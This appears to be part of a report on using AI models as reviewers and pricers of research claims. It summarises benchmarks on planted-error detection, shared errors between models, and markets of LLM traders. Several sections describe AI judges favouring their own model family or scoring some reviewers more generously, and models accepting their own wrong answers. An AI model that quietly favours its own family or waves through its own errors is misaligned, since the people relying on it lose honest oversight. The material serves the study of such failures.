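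Every reviewer read a clean copy of each paper and three copies with up to four errors each. The team tested several models with two prompts. One was a single sentence asking for a referee report, and the other was 978 lines of instructions on what to check. It also tested its own system, Skepthical, which combines models from three developers with algebra software, calculations in code and downloads of the cited papers. These are some of the detection rates:

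| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skepthical | 71% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 61% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 37% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 12% | 11% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1% | 2% |

OpenReviewer-8B is a small model trained on about 79,000 human reviews from machine learning conferences. It found almost no mistakes, even in machine learning papers, so learning to write like a reviewer had not taught it to find them.

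The detection rate determines how much a clean review should move a price. Suppose half of all papers contain one serious error and the reviewer never raises a false alarm. If Gemini 3.1 Pro reads a machine learning paper with the one-sentence prompt and finds nothing, the chance of an error falls only from 50% to 47%. If GPT-5.5 finds nothing with the long prompt, it falls to 16%. A pricer that treats both reviews as equally reassuring will overpay for papers that Gemini passed. The operator should measure detection with the exact prompt that the market uses, since a capable model may catch far fewer errors than it could if the prompt simply asks for a probability.

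Giving a model tools doesn't ensure that it uses them. Claude Code could download cited papers but never did, and it found 27% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while Skepthical, which has to download them, found 47%. Skepthical's advantage disappeared in machine learning, probably because the models had already learned much of that literature. Claude Code wrote no scripts to check the numbers when given the one-sentence prompt, but wrote 21 when given the long one.

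On the clean copies, fewer than 10% of the flags from most AI reviewers were clearly wrong. But complaints about mathematics were less reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of them were judged false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. A market that lowered its price for every alleged mathematical error would often underprice sound work.

Because LLMs also did the scoring, the benchmark needs the same tracing described earlier for markets. Three judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, decided by majority whether a review had identified a planted error. Every major model tested therefore shared a developer with one of the judges. The judges were unanimous in 93.5% of cases, so one biased vote could have been decisive only in the remaining 6.5%. A Claude model then rechecked about a third of the cases using the full paper, which reversed only 2.7% of all verdicts. A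 preference for models from the same developer would have to be concentrated in a few systems to explain gaps as large as those in the table. The panel would not protect against an error that all three judges made, but each judge had a description of the planted error, which makes its task much easier than the reviewer's.

Zubeldia and colleagues checked for false alarms in mathematics differently, using Skepthical's own mathematics module to decide whether each complaint was right. The same module had helped produce Skepthical's complaints, so it would tend to approve them. Skepthical's low false-alarm rates, 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning, may therefore be underestimates. The module could also mistakenly count other systems' valid complaints as false alarms.

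The design allows a rough test of whether models overlook errors made by their own family. A Claude model planted the errors in astrophysics and a Gemini model planted those in machine learning. If models do overlook such errors, Claude's detection rate should rise more than Gemini's from astrophysics to machine learning, and it did with both prompts. With the long prompt, Claude's rate rose by 19 points and Gemini's by 14. With the short one, Claude's rose by 7 points and Gemini's fell by 1. But each of those differences has a margin of error of about 13 points, and the two fields differ in other respects. A proper test would have each family plant errors in the same papers.

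Planted errors also leave out much of what determines whether a claim replicates. The benchmark deliberately excludes questions about whether experiments are adequate or controls are missing, because these rarely have a clear right answer. In the running example, every number and citation could be correct despite the double use of the judge, and a reviewer could score 100% on this benchmark without ever noticing a flaw like that. A misquoted number from another paper, on the other hand, may not affect whether the main claim holds.

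### When AI reviewers raise the same points

Kim and colleagues instead asked whether the criticisms in AI reviews are any good. They recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI agents that could read the manuscript, the supplements and the code. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had supported it.

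| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer but raised more important points. Only GPT-5.2's lead in the last column is statistically significant. The AI reviewers could list at most five criticisms, while human reviewers could list as many as they liked. Kim and colleagues consider this a stricter test for the AI reviewers, but it could also have helped them, because a reviewer limited to five criticisms is less likely to include a typo. When two of the scientists rated the same criticism, they chose the same level of significance only 60% of the time.

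Some of the AI reviewers' mistakes were simple reading errors. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an air pollution paper for ignoring a known bias in climate models, although the paper devoted an equation and several lines to correcting it. Other mistakes, such as demanding data that particle physicists keep within their collaboration, came from not knowing a field's customs. An AI that made these mistakes when pricing claims would underprice sound ones, probably most of all in specialised fields.

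The most important finding for a market with several AI pricers is that two AI reviewers make the same criticisms more often than two human reviewers do. Kim and colleagues paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper, and counted a pair as a match if both were the same complaint about the same part of the paper. The match rate was 21% between two AI reviewers, 3% between two humans, and 5% between an AI reviewer and a human.

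These percentages are shares of pairs of criticisms, not of individual criticisms. Two human reviews with seven criticisms each, the median number, make 49 pairs. A match rate of 3.4% therefore means fewer than two matches, or about a quarter of each list, which agrees with the 25.8% Kim and colleagues found by counting criticisms directly. Two AI reviews with four criticisms each make only 16 pairs, so a rate of 21% means about three matches. If no criticism matched more than one other, the two reviews would share about three of their four criticisms. The AI reviewers therefore shared more than 21% of their criticisms, but the sevenfold contrast with humans is partly due to their shorter lists.

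The team used an LLM, GPT-5.4, to identify which criticisms matched. It agreed with human labels on 92.7% of 164 test pairs, and the team corrected the rates for its errors. The correction greatly affects the human figure, because when true matches are rare, even a few false ones make up much of the total. The three AI reviewers also shared one prompt that fixed the format of their criticisms. Different prompts might have produced more variety.

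Overlap alone doesn't show whether reviewers share blind spots or are good at reviewing, because two excellent reviewers would both find a paper's fatal flaw. Much of the overlap here looks like competence. About three quarters of the AI criticisms had a counterpart in at least one human review, and more than 80% were correct, both among those with a counterpart and among those without.

If AI reviewers share blind spots, they should tend to miss the same criticisms. On average, each of the three AI reviewers raised 36% of the human criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported. If they had missed criticisms independently, together they would have raised 1 − (1 − 0.36)³, or about 74%. They actually raised 59%, about as many as two independent reviewers would have, and all three missed the other 41%.

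Some of those 41% may not be blind spots, since an AI reviewer could have noticed a problem but used its five criticisms on others. When Kim and colleagues later increased GPT-5.4's limit from five criticisms to fifteen, the share of good human criticisms it also made rose from 27% to 42%. Some problems are also harder for everyone to see, so human reviewers would also miss them. Still, the result suggests that an objection raised by every AI pricer on a panel is probably real, but that when none of them objects, the third opinion adds less reassurance than it seems to.

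All 82 papers had human authors and had survived peer review at a selective journal, so the study can't show how AI reviewers treat AI-written papers. It does contain a warning about letting AI systems grade each other. To avoid paying for another 469 hours of expert time, Kim and colleagues built an automatic benchmark in which an AI judge rates the criticisms instead. They tested three candidate judges and found that each agreed with the scientists about as often as the scientists agreed among themselves. Yet the benchmark gives much higher marks to two of the three reviewers:

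| Reviewer | Good criticisms, rated by scientists | Good criticisms, rated by an AI judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 60% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50% | 53% |

The benchmark uses 78 papers instead of 82, too small a change to explain a 29-point rise. Unless the benchmark applies a looser standard of significance, the AI judge is more generous than the scientists, and much more so to some reviewers than to others. This was not visible in the agreement figures because most criticisms are correct and well supported, so a judge that approves nearly all of them will agree with the experts nearly every time. An operator should therefore check an AI pricer's calibration separately for each generator rather than rely on how often it agrees with human experts.

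## Measuring the errors that generator and pricer share

A pricer with no self-preference can still price a claim too high. In the running example, removing model A's self-preference would lower its price for the flawed paper only from 80 cents to 76, because model A accepts the double use of the judge when pricing the paper, just as it did when writing it.

A pricer may be much worse at catching the errors its own model tends to make than at catching errors in general. Suppose half of all papers contain one serious flaw and the pricer never raises a false alarm. If it catches 80% of flaws, a paper that it passes has a 17% chance of being flawed. But if it catches only 30% of the flaws its own model tends to make, a paper by that model that passes has a 41% chance of being flawed. An operator who tested the pricer on a mixed set of flaws would put that chance at 17% instead of 41%.

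### What counts as a shared error

The simplest measure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the measure leaves those questions out. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) calculates it for every pair of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Among 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the figure was 60%, compared with a third by chance.

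It doesn't reveal how often both models err, however. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that covers every question and corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

- c_obs is the observed agreement. For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, add up the products, and then average over all questions. If the models give only a single answer, this is the share of questions on which they agree.
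- c_exp is the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy. If the models are right with probabilities a₁ and a₂ and each question has k options, it equals a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1).

A similarity of 0 means that the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means that they always agree.

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Unrelated models would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3 = 65.3% of the questions. If these two are both right on 70 questions and give the same wrong answer on 6, they agree on 76%, so their similarity is (0.76 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.31. The table compares this pair with two other pairs with the same accuracy and also shows the error correlation, which depends only on whether the models are wrong on the same questions.

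| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 70 | 64 | 70 |
| Only one right | 20 | 32 | 20 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Same answer when both err | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Error correlation | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Similarity (Goel and colleagues) | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Pair 2 looks the worst on the first measure, but its models fail together no more often than unrelated models would. The models in Pair 3 never give the same wrong answer, but their similarity is above 0 because they are right on the same questions.

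A contract on a research claim has only two outcomes, so any two pricers that are wrong about it are wrong in the same way. The first measure would be useless here because it would be 100% for every pair of pricers, but the other two would still work. The operator could also ask each pricer for the most likely reason the claim would fail, and count how often two pricers both miss the real reason.

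### Are better models more alike?

Both 2025 studies found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. On HELM, the regression by Kim, Garg and colleagues implies that two models one standard deviation above average in accuracy choose the same wrong answer about 13 points more often than two average models. Having the same developer adds only 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which includes only open models, higher accuracy adds about 5 points, a shared developer 7 and a shared base architecture 8.

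Some of the errors that strong models appear to share may be correct answers marked wrong. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake. Such questions make up a larger share of a model's counted errors when it makes few real ones.

The developer's name also does not always show which models are related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public link between them. An operator who had listed them as unrelated in the map of judgements would have found the mistake by measuring their shared errors.

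Shared errors affect how a judge scores other models. Kim, Garg and colleagues used each judge's own answers as the answer key. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right and a weaker model gets 60 right. If both are right on 55 questions and give the same wrong answer on 9, the weaker model scores 64. A stronger model that gets 95 right might score only 80, because it loses marks wherever it is right and the judge is wrong. On HELM, the judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. A pricer that relies on its own view of the answer would misprice research in the same way, and would underprice the best generator most.

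Goel and colleagues asked nine judges to decide, without an answer key, whether free-text answers were correct. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after adjustment for accuracy. A pricer from another developer may therefore still favour a generator that makes similar mistakes.

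Tests on 2026 models show that shared errors persist, but not whether the trend has continued. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they took the questions that at least one got wrong and calculated the share on which both gave the same wrong answer. That share would be 20%, 11% and 0% for the three invented pairs. They then subtracted the agreement expected by chance and rescaled the result so that 1 is the maximum. The pairs whose ordinary writing was most alike averaged 0.167, and the least alike still averaged 0.086.

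Tieman and Markou measured how alike the models were by compressing their answers to open-ended questions, since two texts with similar patterns compress better together. The measure could give an operator only a rough way to screen pricers before any claims settle. After adjusting for ability and similarity of meaning, its rank correlation with shared errors was −0.216, or about 5% of the remaining variation.

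Their chance correction uses the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer is, so it removes some of the agreement on mistakes that nearly all models make. These mistakes are the worst for a market because replacing the pricer doesn't help, so an operator should also report the uncorrected figure.

Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that combining models from different developers reduced error correlation only slightly. Among 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average error correlation on a mix of benchmarks was 0.53 for models from the same developer and 0.46 for models from different developers. On a harder benchmark, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

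Comparing models two at a time can also hide failures shared by the whole group. Suppose three pricers each miss half of all flaws, and any two of them both miss a quarter, as independent pricers would. Depending on how the misses overlap, the share of flaws that all three miss could be as high as a quarter or as low as zero. In Chen's test of 67 models on 330 maths problems, all 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of problems, about 2.5 times the share predicted from the pairwise correlations. That is only 17 problems, so the ratio could be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.4.

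The format of the test made an even larger difference. Chen gave models graduate-level science questions first with answer options and then without. With options, every question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, all the models failed on the same 10 of 79 questions (12.7%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 22%). Guessing probably explains much of the difference, because if 20 models guess at random among four options, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one is right. A pricer has to notice a flaw without a list of possible flaws to choose from, so multiple-choice tests probably make a panel of pricers look safer than it is.

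Multiple-choice tests can also exaggerate shared errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the largest common pattern among 24 models, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern depended mostly on one very small model, so it is unlikely to matter much for capable pricers. Rotating the answer options is still an easy precaution.

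### When a model checks its own wrong answers

The most direct evidence about a shared blind spot comes from giving models wrong answers to check, including some of their own. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verification Mirage* with six vision-language models, which take both images and text. The models answered questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh session, with the image and the question but without the correct answer.

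On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. They also rejected many correct answers, and gave the wrong verdict 48.5% of the time overall. But in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, they were more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a correct one.

The 71.0% alone doesn't show that a model is worse at catching its own errors than other models' errors. To test this, Jin and colleagues had every model judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model had written each one. Some models accept more answers than others, and some write wrong answers that are harder to spot, so they adjusted for both. All six models were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times higher, depending on the model.

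Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a model accepts 50% of other models' wrong answers, its odds of accepting one are 1. Multiplying those odds by 2.32 gives an acceptance rate of about 70% for its own wrong answers, and multiplying by 8.53 gives about 90%. In a market, a pricer with an odds ratio of 8.53 would catch half of the errors in other models' papers but only about a tenth of the errors in its own.

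A model might accept its own wrong answers because it favors its own wording, which is self-preference, or because it would make the same mistake again. A second experiment supports the latter explanation. When the models solved the problems again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they repeated the error, or gave an answer compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases. A pricer that works out its own estimate before reading the paper's conclusion may therefore reach the same wrong conclusion.

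Jin and colleagues also replaced each image with a similar one from the same dataset. The models still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers that they had accepted before, and 70.4% of the right ones. Some of the replacement images may have supported the same answers, but the small difference suggests that the image did little to help the models tell right answers from wrong ones. An operator could adapt this test by replacing a paper's results with those of a similar experiment that failed. If the price hardly changes, the pricer is probably not using the evidence.

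Repeated checking did not solve the problem either. Models revised their answers over five rounds, using their own verdicts as feedback. Depending on the dataset, between 67% and 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong but accepted at the end, and at most 5.9% were corrected.

Asking a narrower question worked better. The model first solved the problem again without seeing its original answer. If the two answers differed, it wrote a question about the visible detail that would decide between them, and a fresh session answered that question without seeing either answer. In the first trial, this caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers and overturned 12.1% of the correct ones. The method can't catch an error that the second attempt repeats, which may be why it missed most of the errors.

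In the running example, the operator could ask model A which model chose the training method and which model measured its success. Model A can probably read both answers from the paper, even if it doesn't see a problem with them. A fixed rule could then lower the price whenever the answers are the same. But someone has to recognise the flaw before writing the rule, so this protects the market only against known blind spots.

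The experiment's figures shouldn't be applied directly to research pricing, because the six models are small and open, and medical images are unusually difficult for them. In a separate comparison, Jin and colleagues found that five models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 points more often on medical benchmarks than on general ones.

Stronger models show a more mixed pattern. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check solutions to difficult maths problems. Gemini and GPT-5 both did worst at catching errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's poor result on its own work may only mean that its errors were hard to spot. All three models were best at catching errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them. An operator who upgrades the generator may therefore need a better pricer just to catch the same share of errors.

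### Errors that a fresh session can remove

Models also miss errors in their own answers that they can recognise elsewhere. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) planted the same error either in a user's message or in a model's own unfinished answer, and measured how often the model still reached the right result. The "self-correction blind spot" is one minus the ratio of the two success rates. If a model recovers from 80 of 100 errors in the user's message and from 28 of the same 100 errors in its own answer, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80 = 65%.

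The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that had not been trained to reason at length, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Since the error was identical in both places, the models had the knowledge to correct it but often didn't use it. Adding "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%.

A pricer that reads a finished paper in a new session avoids most of this problem, because the error no longer appears in its own unfinished answer. If a research agent instead prices its claim at the end of the session in which it wrote the paper, the operator can fix this by moving the pricing to a new session.

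But a new session doesn't remove a shared error. Tsui also collected errors that models had actually made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if someone else had made them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui notes that the models may not have had the knowledge to catch the rest, but the operator gets a wrong price either way. The contrast with the planted errors is another reason not to rely on planted-error tests alone.

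Before blaming a shared blind spot, the operator should check that the pricer could have seen the problem. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked three judges to find unsupported claims in texts, with and without the source material. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad claims caught and the share of good claims passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Even the most expensive judge, which cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, did far worse without the source than any judge did with it. In the running example, the pricer has a real blind spot if it overlooks the double use of model B, which the paper describes, but not if it overlooks methods that the paper omits.

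Evidence from outside the paper can also make a same-model check more useful. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several reasons a model can catch its own earlier errors: it can concentrate on one claim, look up a source, recalculate a number, compare conflicting attempts, or follow a human-written checklist. If model A recounts the entries in a results file, it may find an arithmetic mistake it made as author. But if it recounts the false answers using model B's labels, it will get 200 again.

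### Does a second model help?

An operator who can run two reviews of each paper has to decide whether the second should come from a different model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in total. Claude reviewed them in new sessions, and so did GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models.

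One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the errors, or 56.7%. Two reviews by Claude found 64, or 42.7%. The 14-point difference has a 95% interval of about 7 to 22 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The difference may have come from GPT-5.4's ability as a reviewer rather than from its being a different model. On the 29 items with complete data, the mixed pair found 56.6% of the errors and two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52.4%, but the difference is not statistically significant. Adding a weaker model is less promising. On a score that combines errors found with false alarms, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model, did worse than Claude reviewing its own work (24.0% against 28.6%).

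The two models tended to miss the same errors. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, but together they found only 85. If their misses had been independent, they would have found about 96. The second review therefore caught fewer new errors than its detection rate alone would suggest. Shared training may not explain the whole shortfall, because some errors may have been hard for any reviewer to find.

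A second model can also add its own errors. Of the 1,995 false alarms from the other models, Song attributed 187 to the reviewer's own training. In most of these, the reviewer had flagged a real feature or tool as nonexistent. A pricer with outdated knowledge could underprice sound research for the same reason.

Song lists serious weaknesses in the data:

- Claude's reviews survive only as summaries that another session wrote into files. Song dropped one set from a different condition because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files.
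- The three sets of reviews by Claude in new sessions found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline comparison uses the highest. Across all the sets, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30% to 43%.
- A program decided whether a review had found an error, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. Naming the right line was enough, even if the complaint was about something else.
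- The program compared keywords with descriptions in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the headline comparison were in English. It may therefore have missed some errors that Claude found.
- GPT-5.4 could read files in its working folder, and Song has no record of which folder that was. None of its findings mention the answer files, but that doesn't prove it had no access to them.

The language problem matters especially because it could have created part of the difference between the two pairs. The errors were also planted, rather than ones Claude made naturally. The experiment gives a reason to try a second capable model, but not a reliable estimate of how much it will help.

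### Separating shared errors from ability

To find out whether a different model helps, the operator needs papers from at least two generators and must have both models check every paper. The flaws should be ones the generators made themselves. In this invented example, the cells show the share of flaws each pricer missed.

| Author of the flawed papers | Model A misses | Model C misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
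| Model A | 70% | 45% |
| Model C | 50% | 55% |

Model C catches more of model A's flaws than model A does, but this may be partly because model C is the better reviewer. On average, the models miss 62.5% of their own flaws and 47.5% of each other's. The 15-point difference is a better estimate of the effect of checking their own work, because averaging cancels out differences between the models, as in the earlier tables of prices. With 100 flaws from each author, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. With more models, the operator can report results separately for a pricer's own model, other models in its family and unrelated models, as *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) does.

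The operator should ask pricers for written reasons as well as prices. A pricer that lowers its price only because the sample looks small has still missed the double use of the judge, and may price the next paper too high if it has the same flaw and a larger sample.

If the operator relies on AI reviewers to find the flaws, the list will leave out those that all AI reviewers miss, and the test will understate how common shared errors are. Failed replications that don't rely on the same models avoid this problem. But someone still has to work out why each claim failed, and if an AI system does that, it may overlook the same flaw.

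## Working out what shared errors do to a market price

A market with ten AI traders may be safer than a single AI pricer. How much safer it is depends on how often the traders are wrong about the same claims, and on whether a trader who notices a shared error can earn enough to make correcting it worthwhile.

### The effective number of forecasters

Averaging forecasts helps because individual errors partly cancel. If ten traders' estimates are each typically off by 20 cents and their errors are unrelated, the average is typically off by 6.3 cents. But averaging does not reduce an error that all ten make.

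The effective number of forecasters turns this into a head count. For N equally accurate forecasters, with an error correlation of ρ between any two of them,

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

The formula comes from comparing variances. If each forecaster's errors have variance σ², the error of the average of N forecasters has variance σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N. With n independent forecasters, that variance would be σ²/n, and the effective number is the n that makes the two variances equal. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling.

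Ten traders with an error correlation (ρ) of 0.70 are equivalent to 10/7.3, or about 1.4, independent forecasters. Adding more traders hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.43.

We calculate that the average of ten such traders is typically off by 17.1 cents, and the average of a hundred by 16.8. Adding one independent human to the original ten helps far more than adding ninety more such traders. Even if her estimates are typically off by 25 cents, giving her about a third of the weight cuts the typical error to 14.1 cents.

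Calculating a correlation involves subtracting each trader's average error, so an error of constant size doesn't change the effective number. For example, the number stays the same if every AI trader pays 10 cents too much for every AI-written paper.

The effective number can also rise while the price gets worse. Suppose the ten traders become more erratic, each in a different way, but their shared errors stay the same size. If ρ falls to 0.40 as a result, the effective number rises from 1.4 to 2.2, but the typical error of the average also rises, from 17.1 to 17.9 cents. An operator should therefore also report σ√ρ, the typical error that would remain with an unlimited number of traders, which is 16.7 cents in both cases.

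Strongly correlated errors also occur outside language models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines 28 models that research groups used to forecast COVID-19. Combining the models would have cut the error by 97% if their errors had been independent and unbiased. It actually cut the error by 34%, partly because most of the models were probably biased as well as correlated.

### Ten LLM traders on a quiz

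*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* tests a market whose traders are copies of one model. The main experiment gave each of ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, $100 of play money. They traded on questions with one right and one wrong answer, taking turns in random order for three rounds. Each copy saw the current price, picked an answer and stated its confidence. If its confidence was higher than that answer's price, it bought, spending more when the gap was larger. Money carried over between questions, so accurate traders gained influence.

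The researchers also measured error correlation outside the market, using four small models from different developers. The average correlation was 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between runs of different models. These runs included no market prices, so traders copying each other can't explain the 0.68.

The study converts these figures into 1.4 and 2.2 effective forecasters for a group of ten. Reaching 2.2 would require ten different models. For a group with five copies each of two models, we calculate an average correlation of 0.52 and about 1.7 effective forecasters.

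Adding copies to the market made little difference. The market picked the right answer 67.6% of the time with five traders, 68.0% with ten, 66.0% with twenty and 69.6% with forty. A single copy working alone was right 70.2% of the time. The study concludes that the ten-trader market fails to match the single copy, but the intervals overlap, so the market could be slightly better or slightly worse. The results are evidence against independent errors, because a majority vote of ten traders who are each right 70% of the time would be right about 90% of the time if their errors were independent (our arithmetic, splitting ties evenly).

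The study attributes much of the correlation to preference training. In the method it examined, developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to make the preferred answer more likely. After this step, error correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version of the open model Tulu 3 and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a version about nine times larger. A third comparison showed an even larger rise, but that model was barely better than chance before the training.

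Preference training changed the models' accuracy as well as their correlation, so a higher correlation doesn't always mean a worse price. Suppose the price of an answer is the share of ten copies of a model that choose it. We calculate from the published figures that preference training would have worsened the small model's Brier score from 0.27 to 0.29 and improved the large model's from 0.22 to 0.18. The large model's accuracy rose from 68% to 78%, which outweighed the extra correlation.

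Giving the ten traders different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered their error correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was 73.2% with roles and 70.4% without, again with overlapping intervals. Roles are easy to try, but they can't supply knowledge that the underlying model lacks.

The questions came from TruthfulQA, a quiz built around common misconceptions, which models tend to learn from the same human writing. The study acknowledges that this may inflate the correlations. A research claim rarely depends on a popular myth, although a bad habit common in published research could have a similar effect. The models tested are also far weaker than those that would price research in late 2026, so an operator should use the formula but measure ρ on the market's own claims.

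Traders who behave alike can improve a price if their beliefs are correct. In the simulated financial market of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), LLM traders shared accurate information, and prices followed the asset's real value more closely as they replaced traders who acted at random. *Machine Spirits* (2026) shows that LLM traders who misjudge the value can produce price bubbles. This happened with five models in markets where every trader ran on the same LLM. For four of the five, the traders' shared error was larger than the differences between them.

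### Shared errors or a shared outcome?

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to each give probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions about real events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions had already been resolved, but the prompts did not include the results. Spiro defined a model's error as its probability of yes minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

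The average error correlation between two models was 0.77. It was 0.78 after Spiro dropped 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models act as "a single oracle with noise", worth about 1.3 forecasters. (The formula gives 1.2 for three forecasters, and 1.3 is the limit for an unlimited number.)

The correlation alone can't support that conclusion, because both models' errors include the same outcome. Suppose two people forecast tosses of a fair coin, and each says 0.5 plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. They share no bias, and no one could do much better. But both forecasts are about 0.5 too low when the coin lands heads and about 0.5 too high when it lands tails. The outcome adds 0.25 to the variance of each person's errors, and the noise adds 0.01. The error correlation is therefore 0.25/0.26 = 0.96,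 which would make the pair worth 1.02 forecasters.

Most real questions are more predictable than a coin toss, so the effect is smaller. We used Spiro's published figures to make a rough correction. The models' errors have an average variance of about 0.162, and the average covariance between two models' errors, the part they share, is about 0.125. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the 0.77. The Metaculus community's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions, so the unforeseeable part of the outcomes was probably no larger than that. Subtracting 0.084 from both figures and dividing again gives a correlation of about 0.5.

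The community also made avoidable errors, so the unforeseeable part is probably smaller than 0.084 and the corrected correlation is probably higher than 0.5. The shared outcome therefore explains some of the 0.77, but probably not all. The rest could still come from shared ignorance instead of shared bias, because the models received only each question's title and background, while Metaculus forecasters could follow the news. Two models that lack the same piece of news will be wrong together even if both reason well.

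A fair comparison would have the three models and a group of individual people forecast the same open questions, at the same time and with the same sources. The outcome would then add the same amount to the covariance of any two forecasters, models or people. If two models still had a higher covariance than two people, the models would share errors that people don't. Comparing correlations would be less reliable, because people who are individually more erratic have lower correlations even if they share just as much error. Spiro compares the 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from earlier research and wasn't measured on these questions.

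The same problem arises in a replication market. Every pricer reads the same paper, and none can know whether the replication will fail by chance. An operator who calculates error correlations from settled claims should therefore include human traders on the same claims. Testing pricers on papers with visible flaws avoids the problem, because whether a pricer finds a flaw doesn't depend on how the replication turns out.

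Disagreement between forecasts is another useful measure, and it doesn't require outcomes at all. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, explain its value with an exact identity:

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean

If two forecasters say 0.6 and 0.8 and the event doesn't happen, their squared errors are 0.36 and 0.64, an average of 0.50. The average forecast is 0.7, and each forecast is 0.1 away from it, so the average forecast has a squared error of 0.50 − 0.1² = 0.49.

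Applying the identity to Spiro's figures shows that the models disagreed more than "a single oracle" suggests. Any two of them typically differed by 25 to 30 percentage points. By our arithmetic, averaging all three would have given a Brier score of about 0.150, which is modestly better than the 0.161 of Claude, the best of the three, but still far worse than the community's 0.084.

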